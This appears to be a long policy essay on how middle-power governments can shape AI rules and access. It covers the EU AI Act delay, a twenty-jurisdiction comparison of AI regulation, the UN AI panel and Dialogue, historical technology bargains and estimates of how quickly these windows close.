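Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's high-risk category covers uses such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

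The Commission proposed the amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025. It argued that the rules were too burdensome and that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. European companies had lobbied for a pause, and a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned that regulation was holding Europe back. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026, and governments gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

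American officials had also criticised the Act, but their pressure probably mattered less. The EU postponed rules that apply to many European manufacturers, banks and employers, but it did not postpone the rules for AI model makers, and most of the largest of these are American.

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry called the compromise's changes too slow, while digital-rights groups thought they went too far. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the high-risk rules excessive and argues that Brussels only gave itself more time. Meanwhile, regulators have started work on the parts already in force. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that in September the board of national AI authorities discussed enforcement priorities and recent incidents.

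### How the model makers responded

In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that explains in detail how model makers can meet their duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

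A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way. The code has little legal force. Under the Act, only official technical standards give a company a presumption that it complies, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet exists for general-purpose models. The Digital Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code binding on everyone.

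The best-known delays of AI products in Europe came before the EU's rules for AI models applied and had other causes. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could interpret images, citing the unpredictability of European regulation, while regulators were questioning the company's use of personal data. Apple held back AI features that year because of a separate EU law on competition in digital markets.

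Whether companies will follow the European rules worldwide depends on what compliance involves. Schwab and colleagues, following Christoph, expect the Brussels effect to be weaker for AI than for data protection, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans fuller paperwork at little cost. Iradukunda replies that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive.

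Both are probably right, but about different duties. A company that tests a model before launching it in Europe has also tested the model that everyone else uses, but it can keep the results from other governments. It is also hard to tell how much of the testing Europe caused, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety frameworks before the code existed.

### Twenty jurisdictions compared

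Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria. They use "middle power" more broadly than usual, to mean any influential jurisdiction without a frontier developer. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched official texts for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when a full search found nothing. An AI model helped extract most of the entries, and a researcher checked each one against the original.

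They found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI. Only 20 were binding, and 15 of those did not define the kind of AI they covered. The documents contained 382 relevant provisions, of which 85, or 22%, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the 85 and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own. Four of the cases show that a jurisdiction could publish many documents without making binding rules.

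| | Provisions | Binding | Do the binding ones reach model makers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 44 | 12 | No |
| Japan | 25 | 0 | None exist |
| India | 20 | 1 | No, only online intermediaries |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 | Yes |

The paper concludes that these governments agree on what to regulate but differ greatly in how much force their rules have. The difference is clearest in testing. Of 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, six are binding, and most let the company or agency check itself. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. When Anthropic did not submit its latest model in September, for example, Britain's institute could not require it to.

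The paper's abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its analysis also counts an article of South Korea's 2025 AI law as such a requirement. The Korean law covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet two other tests. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the strict European duties but not the Korean ones.

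The counts understate the power of some informal rules. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the United Arab Emirates that ignores the central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Such guidance works because the companies already answer to those authorities, which a developer in California mostly does not. The researchers also based their categories partly on the AI Act, which they admit makes the EU look more complete, and they left out military uses.

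Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria had the most demanding bills outside Europe, but none had passed. South Africa had nothing in any of the four areas. Its government withdrew a draft AI policy in April 2026 after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be fabricated, according to *Who Writes AI’s Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an article from the South African think tank SAIIA.

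Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow who doubts that middle powers will build a frontier model together, also doubts that they can regulate one. He recommends that they govern how people use AI within their own borders, which the study suggests most already do. The study adds that governments could give their testing bodies power to act on test results without waiting for a treaty, though the threat would work only if developers wanted to keep access to those governments' markets.

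### The United Nations panel and Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of all governments in which companies and campaigners also take part.

The panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises its main findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also warned that by the time the evidence on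 AI is clear, it may be too late to act, which is the dilemma Collingridge described in 1980. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Estimates of attendance range from 2,200 to more than 4,200 people. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations and over 60 ministers. The main result was a non-binding 18-page summary by the two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia. It describes broad agreement on closing the gap in access to AI, protecting children and helping developing countries build and govern AI themselves.

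There was less agreement on what the rules should protect. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the written statements, in which the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights. Access to the technology was the only theme that recurred throughout. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building capacity first, while most others put safety first.

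The United States has shown little enthusiasm for either body. In February 2026 it was one of two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members; 117 voted in favour. The White House adviser it sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and economic growth. The United States puts more effort into groups it leads, such as Pax Silica. In June it and 34 other countries signed a statement favouring AI growth.

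China supports a central role for the UN and is also building its own organisation. Just Security describes this as a strategy of presenting China as the champion of multilateralism, in contrast to American export controls. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. SAIIA reports that Russia, Brazil and South Africa were among them and that the United States stayed away.

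### New Delhi and BRICS

India hosted a global AI summit in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its New Delhi Declaration, which makes wider access to computing power a goal but does not require anyone to provide it.

BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, wants the UN to lead on AI governance instead of bodies such as the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. It presents this as a matter of national sovereignty and the right to develop. Its members' domestic laws differ widely, so the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) thinks joint bargaining over computing power is more realistic than common rules. Even joint bargaining is difficult, because China sells the chips and models that some of the others would be bargaining for.

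### Influence or attendance

Emrys Schoemaker, who directs a digital governance lab in Geneva, argues that the UN gives latecomers influence. It is the only forum outside the rivalry between the United States and China, so a government can take part without choosing a side. The UN could also help poorer countries pool their money and demand, as African governments are trying to do through the Africa AI Council, created in November 2025. Schoemaker concedes that most of the $60 billion announced for a related African fund has not yet been paid out.

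*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) describes a different opening for countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India. Washington and Beijing cannot easily check each other's claims about AI, so both may need a third country they trust to test and certify systems. That country would provide verification that both leaders lack. But the leaders would have to give it access to their systems, and the twenty-jurisdiction study found that almost no testing body can make a company cooperate.

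SAIIA argues the opposite, that whoever owns the machines sets the terms. Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and the recent declarations have not "added a chip fabricator or a megawatt". Latecomers have also often joined after others had written the text. No African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, the only binding treaty on the subject, and Cameroon and Ghana became observers only in 2025. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that, at a meeting just after the Dialogue, people from civil society, companies and universities were still asking for more than symbolic participation.

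So far, the Dialogue has mostly just let latecomers attend. They could pass a General Assembly resolution without American support, but it would not bind the United States or its companies. At Doha in 2001, poorer countries won their declaration on medicines because richer ones needed their consent for a new round of trade talks. The leading AI powers need nothing comparable from the Dialogue. The Dialogue looks more like the forum that came out of the 2003–2005 internet summit. That forum lasted but had no power over the root of the internet's domain name system.

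Countries can influence AI rules without owning much computing power, so SAIIA's argument goes too far if it means that only the owners can. The EU has little computing power but can still require American developers to test their models, because those developers want European customers. Poorer countries have less to spend, but they could agree at the UN on what safety evidence to require before their governments buy an AI system, and each could refuse to buy systems without it. Japan already sets similar conditions for AI that its government buys.

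The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The May session is the last under the current mandate, so governments that want the Dialogue to continue will have to agree on an extension.

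## How long the windows lasted, and how fast AI's is closing

For each of the ten cases, the table shows when commercial use began, when the parties first settled the terms, and whether anyone reopened them. The health emergencies are split into three rows and the rules for AI into two because their results differed. For bird flu, the count starts when Indonesia stopped sending samples. A minus sign means the parties settled the terms before commercial use began.

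| Case | Commercial use began | Terms fixed | Years between | What the latecomers held | Result | Reopened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | About 1900 | 1906 | 6 | A rival maker, coastal sites, votes | Marconi's stations had to serve rival sets | Extended in 1912 at a planned conference |
| Satellites | 1965 | 1964 | −1 | Telephone traffic | American majority | Yes, in 1971, by a date in the first agreement |
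| Mobile phones (3G) | 2001 | 1999 | −2 | A huge home market | China's own standard, with few users | Yes, by each new generation |
| Indian medicines | Late 1940s | 1972 | About 25 | Control of its own patent law | Freedom to copy new drugs | Yes, in 1995, by American trade threats |
| HIV drugs | 1996 | 2001 | 5 | Indian copies, a veto over trade talks | Right to override patents confirmed | Export system added in 2003 |
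| Bird flu samples | 2006 | 2011 | 5 | Virus samples | A promised share of vaccines | Talks on other diseases continue |
| Covid vaccines | 2020 | 2022 | 2 | Little that vaccine makers needed | A patent waiver that nobody used | No |
| Internet names | About 1995 | 1998 | 3 | Nothing the United States needed | American control of the root | Yes, in 2014–2016, by Washington |
| Platforms | 1998–2004 | 2018 | 14–20 | Users and advertisers | Companies accepted EU data rules | Not the data rules, but tariff threats ended some taxes |
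| Access to AI models | 2022 | Not fixed | 4 so far | Revenue, sites for data centres | An 18-day cut-off and no guarantee | Washington can do it again |
| AI chips | 2022 | Not fixed | 4 so far | Bottlenecks, money, energy | Exemptions for a few countries | Washington rewrites the rules often |
| EU law on AI | 2022 | 2024 | 2 | 450 million consumers | Binding duties on model makers | Partly, in 2026, after European lobbying |
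| UN bodies on AI | 2022 | 2025 | 3 | Votes | A seat in the discussion | The mandate runs out in May 2027 |

The gap in years does not reliably predict the result. Washington and its partners settled the first satellite terms even earlier in the technology's life than the rules for internet names were set, yet the other satellite members won much better terms seven years later. The EU let the platforms grow for 14 to 20 years before its data rules took effect, and most platforms complied. Lock-in, the textbook reason for a window to close, was clearly decisive only in the fight over the internet's root. American trade threats ended India's freedom to copy new medicines and Canada's digital tax, and neither outcome had much to do with how long people had been using the technology.

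### How well the theories fit

A rival supplier is the best single predictor of good terms. Germany had Telefunken, and the countries fighting for cheap HIV drugs had Cipla. Nobody had a second root for the internet, and poorer countries had few other sources of Covid vaccine. The Europeans are a partial exception. They won their satellite terms in 1971, three years before their own satellite launched, because they had a credible plan and also controlled the telephone traffic. But a rival supplier protects a country only within one industry. India could make its own medicines and still had to change its patent law, because its clothing makers needed American customers.

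Market size worked well as leverage against companies. Qualcomm cut its royalties to stay in China, and Google paid Canadian publishers. It worked much less well against the American government, which could answer with tariffs on unrelated goods. The exceptions are China, which also had rare earths, and so far the EU.

Essential inputs gave strong but brief leverage. China's rare earth controls won a concession from Washington within weeks, and Indonesia's samples started talks within months. In both cases the other side began looking for a way around the bottleneck. Even lasting control of an input doesn't guarantee leverage. Replying to Anton Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj argues that ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines gave the Dutch almost no leverage in the talks over export controls, and attracted more American pressure because the United States could retaliate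 over defence, finance and trade. The Dutch exemption from a 2024 rule suggests that the monopoly gave the Dutch some leverage, though they got the exemption by imposing similar controls themselves.

Fixed dates for new talks helped latecomers only when someone other than the leader could insist on them. An agreement among governments set the INTELSAT date and required the United States to call a conference. The United States promised to end its role in managing internet names by September 2000, but only in its own policy statement, and the date passed without consequence. In AI, the clearest deadline works against the latecomer, because the Emirati company G42's permission to import chips expires in April 2027.

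Only China made deliberate use of new generations of technology, and its companies took about twenty years and three attempts to become leading patent holders. AI developers release new models every few months, but they come from the same companies using the same data centres, so a new model does little to erase the leaders' head start. The kind of opening Pérez describes would need a new method that made today's computers and know-how less valuable. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) calls the laboratories looking for such a method long shots, and thinks a developer with far more computing power would probably find it first.

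Gruber's go-it-alone power explains the failures best. The United States could run the root without anyone's permission, and the space powers could ignore the Bogotá Declaration. The AI case is less clear because companies and governments differ in what they can do alone. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who points out that AI companies recover their costs in the few months after a model's release, before competitors catch up, and that the data centres now being built were planned on the assumption of customers worldwide. American companies would therefore find it hard to go ahead without foreign buyers. But the government that ordered Fable 5 off the market in June was able to ignore this dependence for at least 18 days.

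These comparisons can suggest causes but cannot prove them. If each of the six factors is simply present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations, and the table covers at most 13. The factors also occur together. China had a large market, domestic manufacturers and a new generation of phones all at once, so nobody can say which of them caused the outcome. The cases are famous disputes, so they overrepresent countries strong enough to start one and omit governments that quietly signed the supplier's contract and left no conference minutes. Even the results depend on who is judging and when, since China's 3G standard looks like a failure to a phone user in 2010 and a partial success to a ZTE engineer in 2025.

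### Four measures of AI's pace

More than a billion people were using AI by late 2026, four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The internet took about ten years to reach a billion users, from the mid-1990s, when it opened to business, to 2005. Mobile phones took about twenty, from the first commercial networks around 1980 to 2002. AI spread faster partly because people could use it on the devices and networks they already had.

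The same convenience makes AI easier to drop, so a billion users is weaker evidence of lock-in than it seems. Dependence grows when organisations rebuild their work around a system. As Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes, data accumulates inside a supplier's system, workers learn skills useful only there, and governments hesitate to disrupt services that people rely on. Companies, hospitals and government offices have begun this process with general-purpose AI, while factories and power grids are much less far along.

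A second measure is how far free models lag behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October the research group Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A country that lost access to American models would therefore fall back about three months for most purposes, but about six in cyber defense. Neither figure counts models that companies have not released.

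Leicht expects the gap to widen. In the June interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that followers can keep up because they can see where the leaders are going, and because some of them train their models on the leaders' outputs. Followers can do neither if the best models go only to selected customers. He also argued that leading companies are pulling ahead in computing power and have started to restrict the use of their models for building competing ones. The figures do not support him yet. The gap assumed in the interview was about four months, and Raschka's estimate is slightly shorter. However, the two numbers are not strictly comparable, and most of the restrictions Leicht has in mind are less than a year old.

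The third measure is the price of a rival frontier model. In June 2026, Leicht estimated that a coalition of governments would need about $500 billion over four years to build one.

| Item | Leicht's estimate ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips and the data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Energy rebates and other payments to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff, including compensation for the shares they give up | 65 |
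| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and repurposed computers until the new ones are ready | 25 |
| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The coalition would have to spend about $125 billion a year for four years. If the EU paid alone, that would be roughly 0.7% of its GDP each year. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, cost 0.4% of American GDP at its peak, and the same share of GDP today would be about $122 billion. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, while the EU's programme for large AI data centres has up to €10 billion of public money.

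Leicht thinks that every six months of delay would add at least $100 billion, because the coalition would be competing for scarcer chips, the leading companies would be further ahead, and Washington would be more alert to the threat. That would already put the price at about $600 billion. If the price rose by a fifth every half-year, it would double in two years. Leicht says he is no expert on chips and data centres and claims only the right order of magnitude, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the rate. The free Chinese models give a newcomer a better starting point, but they also make it harder to justify spending $500 billion on something slightly better.

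Finally, AI has begun to speed up its own development. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026, after seeing internal data, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If progress is twice as fast, a three-month lag leaves a model as far behind in ability as a six-month lag used to.

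Diplomacy has not sped up to match AI development. Indonesia's refusal to share samples took about five years to produce an agreement. The UN's scientific panel found that the length of software tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. If that trend continued, five years would allow 8 to 15 doublings.

### What middle powers should do with the time

Leicht expects a window of "low single-digit years rather than decades", according to a summary by the podcast High Variance. In *Cut Off*, published in May 2026, a month before the Fable order, Leicht predicted that access to the best models would soon be scarce and selective. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives three reasons why companies and officials might favour American customers: to stop competitors from copying a model's outputs, to prevent misuse, and to ration computing power when it runs short.

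Leicht's remedy is for countries to trade data centres for access to new models. American companies are short of computing power, and a large data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could offer a gigawatt in one to two years might get a written promise that each new model would be released there at the same time as in the United States. Leicht would have the country sign with the company rather than with Washington, because the company would then have billions of dollars at stake abroad and a reason to lobby against restrictions.

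The record of such deals is thin. Britain's technology agreement with the United States ran into trouble when American negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI partly withdrew from projects in Britain and Norway. None of these deals guaranteed access. Leicht told Reed in an interview that the June order would not have broken a promise of equal treatment, since Americans lost Fable 5 too. That is true of Fable, but American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign ones did, so equal access to the most sensitive models would need a separate security agreement, which Leicht also recommends.

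Access to AI models helps a country only if it uses them. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting AI to their governments and economies. A country that has guaranteed access to every model but adopts AI slowly could still end up worse off than one that adopts it quickly using free models.

#### Building a model or pooling bottlenecks

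*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier AI together before they become more dependent, and cites Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Leicht accepts the reasoning but does not expect anyone to pay for the project. He also rejects the cheaper alternative of a European model that stays a few months behind. He argues that such a model will not be good enough if the United States withholds its best models, and that otherwise Europe can buy American ones.

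This leaves out the most likely cases, which fall in between. Washington might restrict some models for some months, or companies might raise prices. A decent fallback would then improve Europe's terms even if Europe never used it, as a rival supplier does in Nash's model of bargaining. Leicht grants that fallback models weaken American companies' leverage a little and says governments should encourage them where it is cheap. Since free Chinese models already provide much of this fallback, the case for a European one depends mainly on how much Europe trusts China to keep releasing them.

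*The Future's Not Set* proposes that middle powers pool their bottlenecks before they try to build a model. The group could include Canada and Norway, which have energy, alongside the chip industry's suppliers. The United States could split the group under either plan by offering one member a better deal. Pooling is cheaper to try, and a group that survived the attempt would have a better chance of building a model later. But Washington might respond by replacing the members' products, as South Korea did when Japan restricted chemical exports to it. Forethought argues that the only credible threat is to sell chips and equipment to China instead. That would be a more serious threat, but it would risk the American protection most of these countries rely on.

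#### Preparing for several futures

Winter-Levy and colleagues combine the frontier premium with the speed of progress to get four scenarios. They call fast progress with a large premium "Chokepoint World", and the other combinations "Adopt for Advantage", "Transform or Die" and "Tiered Access". They think bottlenecks are valuable in almost all of these scenarios, and most valuable in the dangerous ones, so in their view governments should build bottlenecks before knowing which scenario they will face.

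Measures from late 2026 show fast progress and a gap that is small for general use but about twice as large in cybersecurity. A country could therefore be in two scenarios at once, free to choose among suppliers of office software but dependent on Washington for cyber defence. This is a reason to put scarce diplomatic effort into security access and let ordinary businesses use whatever is cheapest.

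#### Factories as the remaining opening

Brookings thinks the window is still open, mainly for AI that runs machines. American companies dominate office software but are much less established in factories, hospitals and railways. China is the stronger competitor there, and installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on uses where buyers care who controls the system, such as power grids, ports and telecommunications. Europe, Japan and South Korea could agree to buy from each other. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases, far more than any government will invest in AI directly.

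Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organisations, aims to build a model that handles text, images and other data around 2028 and one for robots around 2030. It will use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so American export rules will still apply to it. The EU's first large AI data centres should open around the middle of 2028. If METR's estimate is roughly right and holds for other companies, models will improve a great deal before any of these projects is finished. The projects make sense only if their advantage lies in factory data and trust, which foreign companies cannot easily copy.

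Belonging to American-led groups might also limit countries' options. Brookings describes a draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, in which the State Department would tell countries not to combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was evidently aimed at China's new AI organisation, but its wording could also cover a project among allies. The department has not confirmed that it will send the letter.

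#### Does integration strengthen or weaken a country?

Leicht also wants European manufacturers to connect their factories to American models. Sensors on the production line would record which of the model's suggestions worked, and the model would use that data to suggest the next improvement. He thinks such a factory is almost as hard to build as the model, so both sides would need each other. Forethought similarly argues that the more AI a country buys for ordinary use, the more it costs a company to cut that country off.

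The competition economist Cristina Caffarra thinks this gets the bargaining backwards. In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (2026), she argues that a factory built around one AI company's model has no outside option, so the AI company will take most of the gains whatever the contract promised. In an earlier essay, *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she wrote that Europe had already been through this with search engines and app stores, which promised fair access and then changed the terms.

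She is probably right about the typical factory. Suppose a country's manufacturers bring in 3% of an AI company's revenue and would lose 20% of their output while they switched to another model. A break would hurt both sides, but it would hurt the manufacturers far more. Under Nash's rule, that weaker fallback would leave them with a smaller share of the gains.

The argument goes too far in treating this as inevitable. Caffarra also notes that free models have narrowed the gap and are spreading in Europe, so a factory designed to swap one model for another would still have an alternative. Some contracts also survive a change in circumstances. Comsat disliked the renegotiation clause of 1964 but still had to accept the result. It would help a government to know how many weeks its manufacturers would need to replace their model, and it could make a short replacement time a condition of public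 support.

#### Slower institutions, more time

Others doubt that AI's abilities will decide the timetable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. On this view, a country a few months behind on models has years to catch up on using them.

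Leicht concedes part of this. He told Reed that a few months' head start on the research matters little if it takes two years to get a new product off the production line. He thinks the advantage grows as factories automate and each improvement leads sooner to the next. The disagreement is as much about timing as principles, and for manufacturing the slower view fits the evidence better so far. It fits access badly, because an export order can take effect in hours, long before the organisations it affects have adapted.

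RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the gap between middle and great powers will grow, but that the leaders will still depend on others for resources and struggle with adoption themselves. If both are true, latecomers will fall further behind overall but keep some leverage on particular points, so a single closing date for the whole window would be misleading.

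### Four windows

The estimates below are judgments from the ten cases and the measures of AI's pace, and each could be wrong by years.

| Area | How long latecomers can probably still improve their terms | What would lengthen it | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the strongest models | One to two years | Free models staying about three months behind, and closing the gap in cybersecurity | Reliable checks on users' nationality, or companies keeping their best models for themselves |
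| Supply-chain bottlenecks | Five years or more for advanced chipmaking machines and memory, two to four for sites and electricity | A lasting shortage of power in the United States | AI that speeds up the search for substitutes, or sales of key companies to foreigners |
| Domestic law | Ten years or more for large markets | Systems that let users switch suppliers easily | Promises in trade agreements, or tariffs against countries that regulate |
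| International institutions | No clear end, but binding terms are unlikely before 2029 | A need among the leaders for other countries' consent | An agreement between the United States and China that leaves the others out |

#### Access to models

Access is the most urgent. The companies are willing to bargain because they are short of computing power, and that shortage may not last. A large site takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country that signs in late 2027 would offer computers that start running in the second half of 2029. Leicht said in June that he had expected another year to set up such deals and that events were moving faster than he thought.

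Meanwhile, foreign customers have some protection against losing access because companies earn money from them. If Ball is right that a model earns back its costs in its first few months, a company loses a large part of its return whenever Washington closes foreign markets at launch. That protection would disappear for models the companies never sell. It would also shrink if the companies learned to tell Americans from foreigners, because the government could then restrict foreigners without restricting American voters.

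#### Bottlenecks

ASML needed about twenty years to turn extreme ultraviolet light into a machine that factories could use for mass production. A competitor could learn from its success, and AI could speed up the work. Even at three times ASML's pace, a competitor would need nearly seven years, so five years is a cautious estimate of how long this bottleneck will last. Memory has more than one supplier and its production is easier to expand, but Micron, the only large American maker, cannot quickly replace the two South Korean ones.

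Countries have less time to gain leverage by offering sites and electricity, because many can offer them and the first to do so will meet some of the demand.

Countries can also sell their bottlenecks by mistake. Chatham House calls Google's purchase of the British AI company DeepMind in 2014, for more than $500 million, a cautionary tale. Leicht worries that owners of specialised factories will accept offers that seem generous today for businesses that will be worth far more later, and wants governments to screen foreign purchases.

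A long-lasting bottleneck does not mean ten years of leverage. ASML's case suggests that a country acting alone gains little more than relief from new restrictions, so the five years are most useful to a group that can agree on when to use them.

#### Domestic law

Governments have had the most time here because they don't need the leader's consent. India's regulator stopped Free Basics within a year of its launch, and Europe imposed data rules on companies that had operated there for well over a decade. Most of the nineteen jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues compared with the EU could still turn their AI guidelines into law.

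The ten-year estimate applies where companies earn enough to put up with the rules. Even a small country can regulate its own banks, schools and hospitals for as long as it likes, but it cannot expect a foreign developer to test a model on its behalf. A country would most likely lose this window by signing it away in a trade deal. Before they had any discriminatory digital taxes, Malaysia and Cambodia promised not to impose them, and the United States could ask for similar promises about AI in return for lower tariffs. Widespread use of AI would narrow a country's options more slowly, by making it harder to threaten a ban on a system that hospitals depend on.

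#### International institutions

Past negotiations give a rough idea of how long an agreement takes. The INTELSAT conference took 27 months, the two Berlin radio conferences spanned three years, the influenza framework took about four, and TRIPS took about eight. If governments decided at the UN meeting in May 2027 to negotiate a binding agreement on AI, and the talks took between 27 months and eight years, they would finish between August 2029 and 2035.

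They are unlikely to decide that soon, because the leaders want little that the UN can give them. The United States does want other countries to use its technology. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes American leadership in AI as creating a "narrow—and likely diminishing—window" to shape how the technology spreads, and calls emerging economies and middle powers increasingly crucial as partners, customers and suppliers. A group of countries could therefore ask for testing rights or a say over safety standards in return for adopting American systems. They would have to ask before adopting them, while Chinese models are still close enough to be a real alternative.
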